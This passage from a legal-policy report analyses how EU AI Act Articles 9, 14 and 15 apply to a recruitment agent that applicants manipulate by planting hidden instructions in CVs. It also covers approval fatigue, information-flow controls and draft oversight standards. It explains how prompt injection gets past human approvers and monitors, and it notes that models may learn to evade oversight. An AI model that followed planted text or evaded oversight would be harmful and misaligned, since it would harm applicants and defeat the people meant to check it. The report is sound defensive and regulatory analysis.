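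According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, has consistently stressed that human involvement must be meaningful and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. *Liable, but Not in Control?*, an article in the journal *Policy & Internet*, defines "quasi-automation" as the inclusion of humans as a basic rubber stamp in an otherwise automated system.

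In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it, even though the lender formally decided on the loan. An employer that draws strongly on an agent's ranking is in a similar position to the lender.

This supports the effectiveness reading to some extent. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* treats "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms. It would be strange if a click approving 172 unread rejections did not count as human involvement under the GDPR but counted as effective oversight under the AI Act.

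But Article 14 applies to a high-risk system however much people are involved, whereas human involvement affects which protections apply under Article 22 of the GDPR. A solely automated decision can still be lawful under one of Article 22's exceptions, such as explicit consent, if the organisation provides safeguards. Once a person is meaningfully involved, Article 22's protections no longer apply, and Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) worry in *Humanwashing* that the people affected may then learn very little about the decision.

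The two laws also bind different organisations. The GDPR would mainly apply to the employer, which decides how to process the applications, while Article 14 applies to the software company. A recruiter's rubber-stamping is evidence against the software company only if the software's design encourages it. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) suggests that legislators consider clearer common definitions of oversight, intervention and review. Until they adopt such definitions, courts can use one law to interpret the other only by analogy.

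The most important limit of the GDPR test is that it rules out inattentive approval but not approval by an attentive reviewer who has been deceived. Suppose the recruiter reads all eight shortlisted CVs, compares them with the job description and removes one name. Under the Board's standard, that is probably meaningful involvement, but the recruiter would still reject the two candidates the agent had wrongly marked down. The argument that this diligent approval also falls short has to rest on points (a) and (c) of Article 14(4), because the GDPR test doesn't support it.

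### Who answers for a mistaken approval

If the recruiter's click counted as compliance, the software company could answer any complaint with a log entry bearing the recruiter's name. Htin, a lawyer who writes mainly about American negligence law, calls a person in this position a "liability sponge". Htin's example is the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver had been streaming a television programme, so the case involved inattention, not deception. Htin argues that a regulator who requires a task people can't reliably perform is in effect requiring a breach of duty.

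Under the AI Act, however, the recruiter's approval does not relieve the software company of any of its duties. Its system must still resist attacks under Article 15, and the company must continue managing risks throughout the system's life. The employer remains responsible for assigning someone competent to oversee the system. Articles 14 and 26 place no duty on the recruiter personally, although employers can discipline their staff.

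Htin uses a formula from American law, under which a person is negligent for skipping a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the loss, L. European courts are not bound by it, but it helps show whether the recruiter was careless. Suppose one applicant in the batch has planted instructions, the two displaced candidates stand to lose €20,000 between them, and the recruiter's time costs €30 an hour. Reading 172 rejected CVs takes 8.6 hours, so B is €258. If attacks succeed 0.2 per cent of the time, P × L is €40 and the recruiter was right not to read them. At 3.77 per cent, the average that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, P × L is €754 and the recruiter should have read them all. These rates come from different tests, so this is only a rough illustration. Whether the recruiter was careless therefore depends on which model the provider chose, which the recruiter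 may not know.

It may also be hard to establish afterwards what the recruiter saw. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, Phiri (2026) points out that many organisations can show that somebody overrode a system, but far fewer can show what that person saw. A commenter adds that nobody can reconstruct this later unless the system captured it at the time. Both sources are informal, and Phiri promotes a framework for keeping such records, but the point seems right. If the log contains only "approved, 16:52", the recruiter looks responsible because the evidence that would clear them was never recorded.

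The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, will sometimes make it less useful for providers to blame the approver. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products, including software, that reach the market after that date. Bauer notes that it introduces disclosure duties and rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer of a defective product also cannot reduce what it owes a victim because a third party contributed to the damage. If a nurse approved a manipulated request from a hospital's defective AI agent and a patient was injured, the provider could not reduce the patient's compensation because the nurse had approved the request.

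The Directive would not help the two rejected candidates, though. It covers death, injury and damage to private property or data, but not a lost chance of a job. They would have to rely on data protection law or national law, and would first need to find out what had happened. In February 2025, the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims about AI easier to prove.

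### The reply that no control is perfect

A provider can accept much of this and still argue that the Act does not require perfection. Oversight measures must be "commensurate" with the risks, and the residual risk need only be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9(3) also limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If attacks succeed on 0.2 per cent of attempts, the provider could say the remaining risk is small enough.

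This is a good answer to the claim that one mistaken approval proves a breach, but it doesn't show that the approval step reduces the risk. If an attack gets past the model with probability p, and the approver catches a share c of those attacks, the attack succeeds with probability p(1 − c). If p is 0.002 and c is zero, one attack in 500 succeeds, the same as with no approver. The provider is then relying on the model's resistance, which Article 15 already requires, and has offered nothing under Article 14 against this risk.

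The value of c depends on the action. It is probably high for an accurate request to email the applicant database to a stranger, so the approval step would satisfy even the effectiveness reading for that attack. For the two candidates hidden among 172 rejections, c is probably close to zero.

Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" for compliance with the requirements in its section of the Act, which include Article 14. Regulators could therefore reasonably ask a provider that calls its approval step proportionate what share of manipulated requests its approvers catch and what share it had decided would be enough. But Article 9 doesn't name that metric, so a provider might choose one that is easier to meet.

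Article 9(5) also sets the order of the measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. An approval step is a control for the remaining risk. DLA Piper likewise says that human oversight in general should not become "a permanent workaround for an unsuitable system". If the software company could easily have stopped the planted text from affecting other applicants' scores, it will struggle to argue that asking the recruiter to catch the result was a proportionate alternative.

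## The view that approval counts only alongside limits on the system

Under a middle position between the capability and effectiveness readings, an approval step can satisfy Article 14 if the provider has first limited what a compromised agent can do. Suppose the software company redesigns the recruitment agent so that text in one application can't affect another applicant's score. An applicant who plants instructions can still raise their own score, but the recruiter has a fair chance of noticing by reading the eight shortlisted CVs. The approval screen is the same as before, but it now gives some protection against the attack.

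### Oversight of the remaining risk

This view is based on Article 14(2), which directs oversight in particular at the risks that persist after the Act's other requirements are applied. The words "in particular" leave room for oversight of other risks, so a provider with excellent security still has to make oversight possible. But the provision suggests that the provider first reduces risks by other means where it can, and people deal with the rest. Article 14(3) supports this reading by requiring oversight to be commensurate with the risks. An approval step could be enough for an agent with narrow permissions but not nearly enough for the same agent if it can email anybody.

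Under Article 9, on risk management, providers work out how much risk remains. The European Commission's text of the article requires the remaining risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall, so good performance elsewhere can't make up for a serious flaw in the rejections. Providers must also consider how their measures under the different articles work together.

Nannini and colleagues argue that this assessment determines what kind of oversight each action needs. They don't think Article 14 automatically requires a person to approve actions in advance outside biometric identification. If the risk from an action is acceptable without approval, the agent can act and a person can review the result later. When nobody can undo an action, such as a payment or an email to an outsider, later review may leave an unacceptable risk. In that case, the provider needs to include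 a confirmation before the action runs, an undo function where feasible, and settings that let the deployer adjust which actions run automatically.

Live monitoring suits work made up of many small steps, where stopping early prevents most of the harm. For example, some AI recruitment agents conduct first-round screening chats. A recruiter could hardly approve every message, but could watch for chats that go wrong and take over.

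The right level of oversight can also vary between two actions of the same type. Nannini and colleagues think, for example, that a credit score near the decision threshold needs closer oversight. A recruiter could check the applicants ranked just above and below eighth place more carefully, but this would help the two wrongly rejected candidates only if the attack had left them near the cut-off.

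A weakness of this approach is that Article 9 doesn't specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. Providers of recruitment systems assess their own systems, and they can sell an agent more easily if it interrupts people less. They must consider what knowledge and training they can expect the deployer to have, so a company that sells to small employers shouldn't assume that recruiters know what a prompt injection is.

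### Permissions outside the model

A developer can try to limit a system by writing "do not delete files" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work. Nannini and colleagues argue that this "is not a security control", because the model may not follow it. A prompt injection gets the model to follow other instructions, so a rule that works only if the model follows it is likely to fail during an attack.

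They would instead enforce the rule in the software that connects the agent to other programs, so that the forbidden action isn't available. An agent that summarises emails needs to read the inbox, but not to send or delete anything. If its connection to the mail server only allows reading, no planted text can make it send an email.

In their account, a provider must prevent the agent from doing anything its user has no right to do, put the access rules where the model can't get around them, and constrain open-ended powers such as running arbitrary code. They also recommend separate permissions for each type of action, tighter permissions when the agent is working with untrusted material, and logs that show whether the user or the agent started each action. Most of the draft standards were confidential when they wrote, so they inferred these requirements from the Act itself. No authority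 has adopted their proposal.

If the model decides when to ask for approval, planted text may persuade it not to ask. A pause that the surrounding software imposes before every outgoing email works even if the model has been fooled. Nannini and colleagues also want oversight to work as an external constraint, because models may learn in training to evade it.

If one pending approval stops the whole agent, organisations also have a reason to reduce the number of approvals. Nannini and colleagues suggest that the software should trace which planned steps depend on the result of the held action and suspend only those. While the recruiter considers the shortlist, the agent would hold the interview invitations but could carry on with applications for another vacancy. Once the recruiter decided, the software would check the dependent steps again before running them, in case something had changed.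 As of April 2026, Nannini and colleagues knew of no runtime software that could set the right level of oversight for each individual action.

Restricting permissions can't prevent every attack on a recruitment agent. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey that describes attacks in which an agent does harm using only permissions it legitimately holds, and that finds current defences don't prevent them. They expect enforcement outside the model to close this gap. That seems too optimistic here, because the recruitment agent has to be able to score and reject people. Removing its permission to email strangers would stop an attacker from stealing the applicant database, but not from manipulating the shortlist. To prevent that, the provider needs to limit which text can influence which decision.

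### Whether Article 15 covers prompt injection

Article 15 largely determines whether the provider must adopt such limits. Nannini and colleagues cite its cybersecurity rule as paragraph 4, but in the European Commission's text it is paragraph 5. Paragraph 4 covers robustness against errors and faults, including those that arise when the system interacts with people. A deliberate attack comes under 15(5), but if an agent obeyed a prompt injection that a security specialist had innocently quoted in a CV, that would be a robustness problem under 15(4).

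Article 15(5) lists the attacks that a provider's technical solutions must address "where appropriate": tampering with training data, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model make a mistake, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Prompt injection isn't on the list. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) object in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that these threats were already familiar before agents. *Regulating AI Agents*, which they wrote with Noam Kolt, adds that the list focuses on tampering at specific points, whereas an attacker can lead an agent through a series of steps that each look innocuous.

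The reply is that the list follows a general duty, in the same paragraph, of resilience against any attempt by unauthorised third parties to interfere with the system by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the list as non-exhaustive, which fits the word "include" in the text. Even *Regulating AI Agents* accepts that Article 15 is broad enough to cover many forms of manipulation. Planted text also arguably fits one of the listed categories, since the attacker designs it to make the model mistake data for an instruction.

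People who work on compliance already treat manipulated input as a matter for Article 15. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) presents a checklist for recruitment systems, developed with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Its questions under Article 15(5) cover "white-fonting", in which an applicant hides text in a CV by making it the same colour as the page. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also places prompt injection under Article 15.

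The employer's invitation to apply is a weak basis for a provider to argue that an applicant is not an "unauthorised" third party, because the employer invited people to send a CV, not to give its software instructions. The argument that there is no "vulnerability" to exploit is also weak. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that prompt injection is "not a bug", and in a sense the model is working as built, but an attacker can exploit a design as easily as a coding error.

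So Article 15 very probably covers prompt injection. The critics are on firmer ground about how little guidance it gives, since neither the general duty nor the list tells a provider how much resistance is enough. (The scope of the draft cybersecurity standard, on iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page, repeats the same list.)

### Using an approver to fix a security problem

A provider whose agent is easy to hijack might argue, with some justification, that its approval step is the remedy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists review before consequential actions among the main controls for prompt injection. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a Joint Research Centre report on the proposed Act, interprets the cybersecurity duty as applying to the whole system. A system built on an imperfect model could therefore comply if measures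 outside the model, such as an approval step, dealt with the risk.

Another argument follows from Nolte and colleagues, who tie the appropriate level of protection to the remaining risk under Article 9(5). If approvers catch attacks, less risk remains, and the provider could perhaps justify somewhat weaker technical defences.

But Nolte and colleagues also point out that Article 15(5) requires technical solutions, while Article 15(4) also mentions organisational measures. The pause before an action is technical, but the protection comes from the recruiter's judgement, which is not a technical solution.

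If the software company counts the recruiter as part of its defence under Article 15, it can't also count the recruiter as the safeguard against whatever gets past that defence.

It seems most sensible to let a provider count its approval step only against attacks that it has shown approvers catch. The step would count for almost nothing against the manipulated shortlist, so the provider needs a technical fix. The European Commission's report acknowledges that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging technologies. If the recruitment agent were one of them, the software company would have to keep it off the market, even if it added an approval button.

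Limits outside the model also make compliance easier to prove. Punzi and colleagues are also concerned that providers know too little about the models they build on. The software company may not be able to show why the model resists planted text, but it can show that its own software won't send an email to an address outside the applicant list.

### Bounds that people set before the agent acts

Permissions determine what an agent can do, but a deployer also has preferences about what it should do within them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes that, before a run, the person in charge write down rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand over to a human. The agent works within these and pauses when one of the handover conditions arises. Afterwards, the person inspects the logs and the agent's stated reasons and revises the rules for the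 next run.

The paper's main example is a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Approving each reply would remove the reason for having the agent. Reviewing only overall patterns would be too coarse, because the leader's confidentiality requirements differ for journalists, students and collaborators. The paper draws on Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns. As automation increases, monitoring becomes harder to do well, and more of the supervisor's useful work happens before and after the run.

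For recruitment, the employer could fix the criteria and their weights before the agent opens any applications and forbid changes during the run. It could also require the agent to hand over any application containing text that an ordinary viewer wouldn't display. Unlike a new colleague, the agent has no background understanding of the employer's values, so the employer has to state them explicitly.

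One objection is that Article 14(1) requires oversight while the system is in use, whereas the rules are written beforehand. The paper answers that each run includes its own rule-setting, action and inspection, all within the period of use, and calls this "arguably in line with" Article 14. That is plausible for an employer that reviews the rules after each batch, but much less so for one that writes them once and never reviews them. The software company would also have to build the controls for setting the rules, since Article 14 is a duty on providers.

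The bigger difficulty is that an injected instruction can make an agent ignore its rules. If the handover condition exists only as text that the model interprets, it is no more reliable than any other written instruction, such as "do not delete files". The paper accepts that the rules need to be backed by containment mechanisms, and identifies four places where the arrangement can fail: specifying the rules, translating them for the agent, the agent's compliance, and inspection. A prompt injection is presumably a failure of compliance, but it could also undermine inspection if the logs consist of the agent's own explanations.

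The paper is a philosophical account and doesn't measure the drawbacks of this approach. The employer would have to spend time writing and revising rules. Stricter rules would let fewer mistakes through but send more cases back to the recruiter.

### Asking only when an action cannot be shown to comply

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, take a more mechanical approach, and they did measure the cost. Most of them work at Microsoft, which sells agents. Their method, information-flow control, attaches a label to every piece of data the agent handles. In the simplest version, data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything the agent derives from a mixture is untrusted:

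T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U.

The symbol ⊔ means "combine and keep the stricter label". The user's request is trusted, but an email from outside is not. The software permits a consequential action if the agent decided on it using only trusted data, or if the action sends data to recipients who are all allowed to read it. It blocks any other consequential action or refers it to a person. The software does not need to recognise an attack, because it checks where the data came from.

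These systems keep untrusted text away from the planning model. The software stores the text in a variable, and a separate, quarantined model reads it and answers questions about it. The planning model can pass the variable along without seeing what it contains.

In earlier tests, systems with this protection completed up to 30 per cent fewer tasks than unprotected agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office work. Kolluri and colleagues consider that comparison unfair, because the unprotected agents would in practice need a person to approve their consequential actions. They propose reporting the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals per task. The protected agents do better on this measure. A basic version cut approval requests by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks, and their own agent, Prudentia, cut them by a factor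 of up to 1.9 compared with existing designs.

On another benchmark, WASP, where no task's steps depend on what the untrusted material says, Prudentia needed no approvals. A recruitment shortlist, however, has to depend on what the applicants wrote. An information-flow system would therefore request approval for every shortlist, honest or manipulated, and the recruiter would be no better informed.

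The tests also don't measure whether a person would catch an injected action, which is the question that matters most for Article 14. Kolluri and colleagues ran them without attacks and assumed that the person would approve every request on the tasks the agent completed, so the results show only how often the agent would interrupt somebody. Fewer requests might help people pay attention to each one, especially if approval fatigue is as serious as Mitchell and colleagues believe.

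Prudentia could make matters worse by letting the user endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted, instead of approving actions one at a time. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user endorses the email once and the agent then does all ten. If the email also contains planted instructions, a single mistaken endorsement lets the agent carry those out without asking again. A recruiter who endorsed a folder of 180 applications would have removed the protection entirely.

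The quarantined model is more useful for recruitment. Kolluri and colleagues mention designs in which it can return only restricted answers, such as a category from a fixed list. The software company could have a quarantined model read each application separately and return nothing but a score. Planted text could then change only that applicant's score.

Some existing designs already have this property. Punzi and colleagues describe systems that turn each CV and the job description into lists of numbers, or vectors, and score the applicant by how closely they match. A common measure is

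score of applicant i = (xᵢ · j) / (|xᵢ| |j|),

where xᵢ is the vector for the CV and j the vector for the job. No other applicant appears in the formula. Hidden keywords could still raise the attacker's own score.

When the model scores each applicant separately, an attacker who gets onto the shortlist displaces only the applicant who would otherwise have come eighth. If the recruiter reads the eight CVs, notices the unremarkable one and removes it, the displaced applicant moves back up, and the recruiter doesn't have to reread any rejections. However, the model can't compare applicants side by side, which might make close rankings less accurate.

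### Sorting the recruitment agent's actions

On the middle position, a provider would go through the agent's actions one by one. A reasonable result for the recruitment agent might look like this:

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email anyone who is not an applicant, or export the applicant database | Block | The job never requires it, and nobody can recall the data afterwards |
| Change the criteria or their weights during a run | Block | Only the employer should set them, and a change would affect every applicant |
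| Use one application when scoring another | Block | The recruiter would have to reread the rejected CVs to find the damage |
| Invite the shortlisted applicants | Approve beforehand | The choice affects people's chances of a job, and eight CVs are few enough to read |
| Send the rejections | Approve beforehand | Nobody can unsend them, and a rejected applicant may stop waiting |
| Score applications and draft emails | Review afterwards | Nothing leaves the system, and the agent can do the work again |
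| Book interview times for approved applicants | Review afterwards | The recruiter can move an appointment |

The rejections are the most difficult entry. Approving them beforehand means allowing 172 decisions that the recruiter hasn't read, so the approval is worth something only because the software has already blocked the worst kind of interference. Sampling would not solve this without separate scoring. Checking 20 of the 172 rejected CVs at random would take the recruiter an hour and give only a 22 per cent chance of picking at least one of the two wrongly rejected candidates.

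The provider could also have the agent hold rejections until the employer has filled the post, so the recruiter could still correct a mistake discovered during the interviews. The other applicants would wait longer for an answer, which many employers would probably accept for a week or two but not for three months.

Nannini and colleagues want deployers to be able to adjust which actions run automatically, which is harmless for actions like booking interviews. But an employer might also switch off separate scoring to get better rankings. The recruiter would see the same screen as before and wouldn't know that a planted instruction could again push other people off the shortlist. If the software company relies on separate scoring to justify its approval step, it should probably not let customers turn it off.

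## What the draft European standards ask of human oversight

The software company could settle much of this argument in advance if it had an official European standard for human oversight. CEN and CENELEC, through which Europe's national standards bodies write common standards, are working on one, numbered prEN 18229-3. The "pr" marks it as a draft, so following it has no legal effect yet.

### How a standard gains legal effect

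The European Commission starts the standards process by issuing a request. Its current one, the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas. For human oversight, the Commission asked for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 14".

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the draft standards. Its experts come from industry, society and academia, and join through their national standards bodies. Those bodies then hold a public enquiry to collect comments on the draft. The committee revises it, and the national bodies normally vote on the final version before CEN and CENELEC publish it as a European Standard (EN).

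Publication alone has no legal effect either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law assumes it meets the requirements the standard covers. This shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. If one of them investigated the manipulated shortlist, it would have to show that the approval step breached Article 14 even though the software company had followed the standard. (In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the Commission wrote that manufacturers relying on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". That seems too strong if authorities can still disprove conformity.)

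The presumption of conformity extends only to what a standard covers. Under the Commission's request, every standard needs an annex that matches its clauses to the Act and lists any requirements it leaves out or covers only in part. If the annex to the human oversight standard left out Article 14(4)(a), on detecting anomalies, a company could follow every clause and still not be presumed to meet that requirement, which is where approval steps are weakest.

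The first AI Act standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, says it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The software company therefore couldn't use it to defend its approval screen. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates its citation to 14 October, so the final step took about eleven weeks.

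In October, WITNESS, a human rights organisation that takes part in JTC 21, said in *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) that the other standards were due by early 2027. If the human oversight standard meets that date and the Commission reviews it as quickly, it will have legal effect well before Article 14 applies to recruitment systems in December 2027. But JTC 21 has a poor record on dates, having missed the Commission's deadline of 31 August 2025 for completing all ten areas. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it.

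Some of the delay comes from the Commission's checks. The European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that the Commission decided to assess every requested standard before its public enquiry. Commission officials blamed the earlier delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. JTC 21 finished its risk management draft in December 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), but the enquiry version is dated May 2026.

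WITNESS says that company representatives overwhelmingly make up the committees drafting the standards, because few public-interest organisations can spare the time. Companies that sell approval steps can therefore help decide how much the standards require of an approval step. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

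### From Part 1 to Part 3

Anything written about this standard before spring 2026 probably refers to a different document. Human oversight used to be in Part 1 of the series, which AESIA's December 2025 guide lists as "Logging, Transparency and Human Oversight". By March 2026, the Serbian standards institute's record, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026), listed a separate Part 3 called "Transparency and human oversight". Part 3 now covers only human oversight, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists Part 1 as "Logging".

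The German standards body published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). On the British side, BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, in any sector. The software company is therefore the intended reader, but it shouldn't expect a clause about recruitment. (The Commission's request promises specific requirements for sector rules on human oversight in its section 2.5, but that section contains none.)

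DIN sells the draft from €105.20 and offers only the contents list for free. The headings and page numbers show which topics the draft covers and roughly how much space each gets, but not what a provider must do. This report therefore infers from the headings how the draft applies to the recruitment agent, and the actual clauses could be stricter or looser than these inferences suggest.

Access to the finished standards may become easier. The Court of Justice held in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The Commission has since proposed free repositories for standards developed under EU law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree.

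### Risk scenarios and reaction time

The main part of the draft, clause 5, begins with objectives and then connects oversight to risk management. This is how the six subclauses of 5.2 might apply to the recruitment agent:

| Subclause | Heading | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1 | Identification of risk scenarios | Planted text in one application changes other applicants' scores |
| 5.2.2 | Reaction timeframe | The time the recruiter has before the rejections go out |
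| 5.2.3 | Selection and documentation of measures | Why the company chose an approval step, and what else it considered |
| 5.2.4 | Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Hard to claim, because rejections can wait |
| 5.2.5 | Overload and conflict | One button for 172 rejections |
| 5.2.6 | Review of oversight assignments | Whether the same recruiter should still be the approver a year later |

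The reaction timeframe could matter a lot for approval steps. A person can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm happens.

For the recruiter, noticing takes by far the longest. Reading the 172 rejected CVs takes more than a working day, so the recruiter cannot finish if the employer wants the rejections sent the same afternoon, but can if the agent holds them for two weeks. The approval screen is the same in both cases, so a provider that took this subclause seriously would have to consider the schedule as well as the screen.

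In 5.2.4, the drafters at least consider that people sometimes can't intervene in real time, which *Regulating AI Agents* criticised the Act for overlooking. A provider might use the subclause to justify leaving out real-time intervention. That could be reasonable for a system that has to balance an electricity grid within milliseconds, but it would then matter what the drafters require instead. The recruitment agent's provider would have a much weaker case, because the agent doesn't need to send an email within milliseconds.

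The subclause on overload covers the problem that Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. A recruiter with five vacancies of this size each week would need 43 hours a week just to read the rejected CVs. If the final standard required providers to set a maximum workload per approver, an assessor could check it. If it only required them to consider overload, the software company could write a paragraph and move on. ("Conflict" might mean two overseers who disagree, or an overseer with competing duties.)

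### Three kinds of measure and no obvious place for approval

Clause 5.3, on categories of oversight measures, has a general subclause and one each for retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Judging by the headings, the clause has no general category for a person who allows or refuses an action before it runs, which is the kind of oversight many agents have.

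This is an inference, and other explanations are possible. The drafters may regard an approval request as an alert and a refusal as the intervention. They may regard the shortlist as a finished output, which the recruiter reviews retrospectively even though nobody has acted on it yet. Or they may deal with approvals in the general subclause.

They may also have moved away from approvals on purpose. Someone who monitors a system or responds to alerts is much closer to what *Constitutive vs. Corrective* defines as an overseer than someone who must approve each email before it goes out.

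If the final text doesn't include approvals, a company that relied on an approval step alone wouldn't be following the standard and wouldn't get the presumption of conformity. It wouldn't automatically be in breach of Article 14, because the standards are voluntary and it could try to prove compliance another way. I expect most providers would add one of the three listed measures, though these would help the recruiter to very different degrees.

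In a retrospective review, a second recruiter might reread some of the rejected CVs after the rejections have gone out. A random sample would need 134 of the 172 CVs, nearly seven hours' reading, to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the two wrongly rejected candidates. If the recruiter spotted the mistake and the post was still open, the employer could offer a late interview.

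Alerts look more promising than approval requests, which appear whether or not anything is wrong. An alert gives the recruiter evidence of a possible attack, as long as it comes from software that the planted text can't influence. Suppose a filter outside the model flags 90 per cent of the applications that contain hidden instructions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. In a batch of 180 with one attacker, it would flag four or five applications on average, and the recruiter could read them in about a quarter of an hour.

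Continuous monitoring would probably help the least here. A person can't follow an agent that reads 180 applications in a few minutes. They could watch summary figures, such as the average score, but those figures would hardly change if one applicant moved up and two moved down.

### What providers can leave to deployers

Article 14(3) doesn't specify how much oversight a provider may leave to the deployer. Clause 5.4 has subclauses on the conditions for measures that deployers carry out, on "limitations on residual risk" and on notifications that the deployer sets up. Presumably the subclause on residual risk limits how much risk a provider can leave to deployers. If so, the software company might not be able to rely on telling employers to reread a sample of rejections when it knows that one application can change another's score.

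Automation bias has its own clause, 5.5, with one subclause on awareness and one on testing, which together take up less than a page. Article 14(4)(b) mentions only awareness, so a duty to test would go beyond its literal wording. Such a duty would also undermine the argument that a notice on the recruiter's screen is enough.

Clause 5.6 covers support and training material to help "designated persons", apparently the draft's term for overseers, interpret the output. The agent's line of explanation on the recruiter's screen is a kind of support. If the final clause accepts the agent's own explanations, a company could meet it with a screen that misleads the recruiter.

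### Disregard, override, reverse, stop

Clause 5.7 sets functional requirements for intervention, with separate subclauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for bringing the system to a safe state. This could weaken the capability reading, which takes the word "or" in Article 14(4)(d) to mean that a provider doesn't need an undo button. If the final standard requires all of these functions, a provider that wants the presumption of conformity will need an undo button anyway, perhaps except for actions that nobody can undo.

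The recruiter can disregard the output by refusing the batch, and override it by replacing the third-placed applicant with someone else. Reversing it is harder, because the agent could change a rejected applicant's status back to "under consideration", but the applicant would already have received the email.

Reaching a safe state also requires more than stopping the agent. If the recruiter presses stop when 90 of the 172 rejections have gone out, a safe halt would have to hold the other 82 and record which candidates the agent has already notified. Otherwise the agent might contact the first 90 again when it restarts, possibly with a different answer.

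### Remote biometric identification

Clause 5.8, which applies only to remote biometric identification, describes something like an approval step. According to DIN's contents list, its first subclause is on "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which sounds like software that holds a match until somebody has reviewed it. Other subclauses cover the review process and its interface, and the reviewers' independence and competence. The clause is about two pages long, more than twice as long as the one on automation bias.

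Article 14(5) requires two people to verify a match separately, but no heading mentions two people. The subclause on independence presumably implements the separation, for example by hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second.

This makes the missing category in 5.3 look a little less accidental. The drafters knew how to describe a check before the action, and they gave it a heading only where the Act requires such a check. The software company doesn't have to follow clause 5.8, but it could benefit from copying parts of it. For example, a recruiter who scored a few applications before seeing the agent's ranking would have an independent opinion to compare it with.

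### The risk management draft

For the risk scenarios in 5.2, the software company will need the companion standard on risk management, prEN 18228. According to the scope in the public sample, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Article 9 left it unclear who judges whether a risk is acceptable, but under this draft the provider does, using its own criteria.

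The software company might decide, for example, that attacks may cost at most one applicant in 10,000 a place on a shortlist. Suppose that 1 per cent of applicants plant instructions, that each attack gets past the model with probability p and displaces two people, and that approvers catch a share c of the successful attacks. The expected number of people displaced per 10,000 applications is then

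10,000 × 0.01 × p × 2 × (1 − c) = 200p(1 − c).

With Gray Swan's 0.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5, the formula gives 0.4 people even if approvers catch nothing. With OpenAI's 3.77 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, it gives 7.5, and the company would meet its criterion only if approvers caught at least 87 per cent of the attacks. But the company could also change the criterion from one applicant to ten, which would still be "objective", and then even the GPT-5.6 Sol result would pass without an approver.

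The draft defines verification as confirming with objective evidence that a requirement has been met, and that evidence may come from reviewing documents as well as from testing. The software company might therefore verify its approval step only by checking that the technical documentation describes one. The draft also mentions usability studies as part of testing in real-world conditions, which would be a natural way to try the approval screen on recruiters. Whether a company has to run one probably depends on the clauses about testing.

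The draft also touches on whether a hostile applicant's attack counts as foreseeable misuse. A note to the definition says that misuse "can be intentional or unintentional", which slightly supports counting it. But another note refers to the behaviour of relevant users, and an applicant who uploads a CV isn't obviously a user of the agent.

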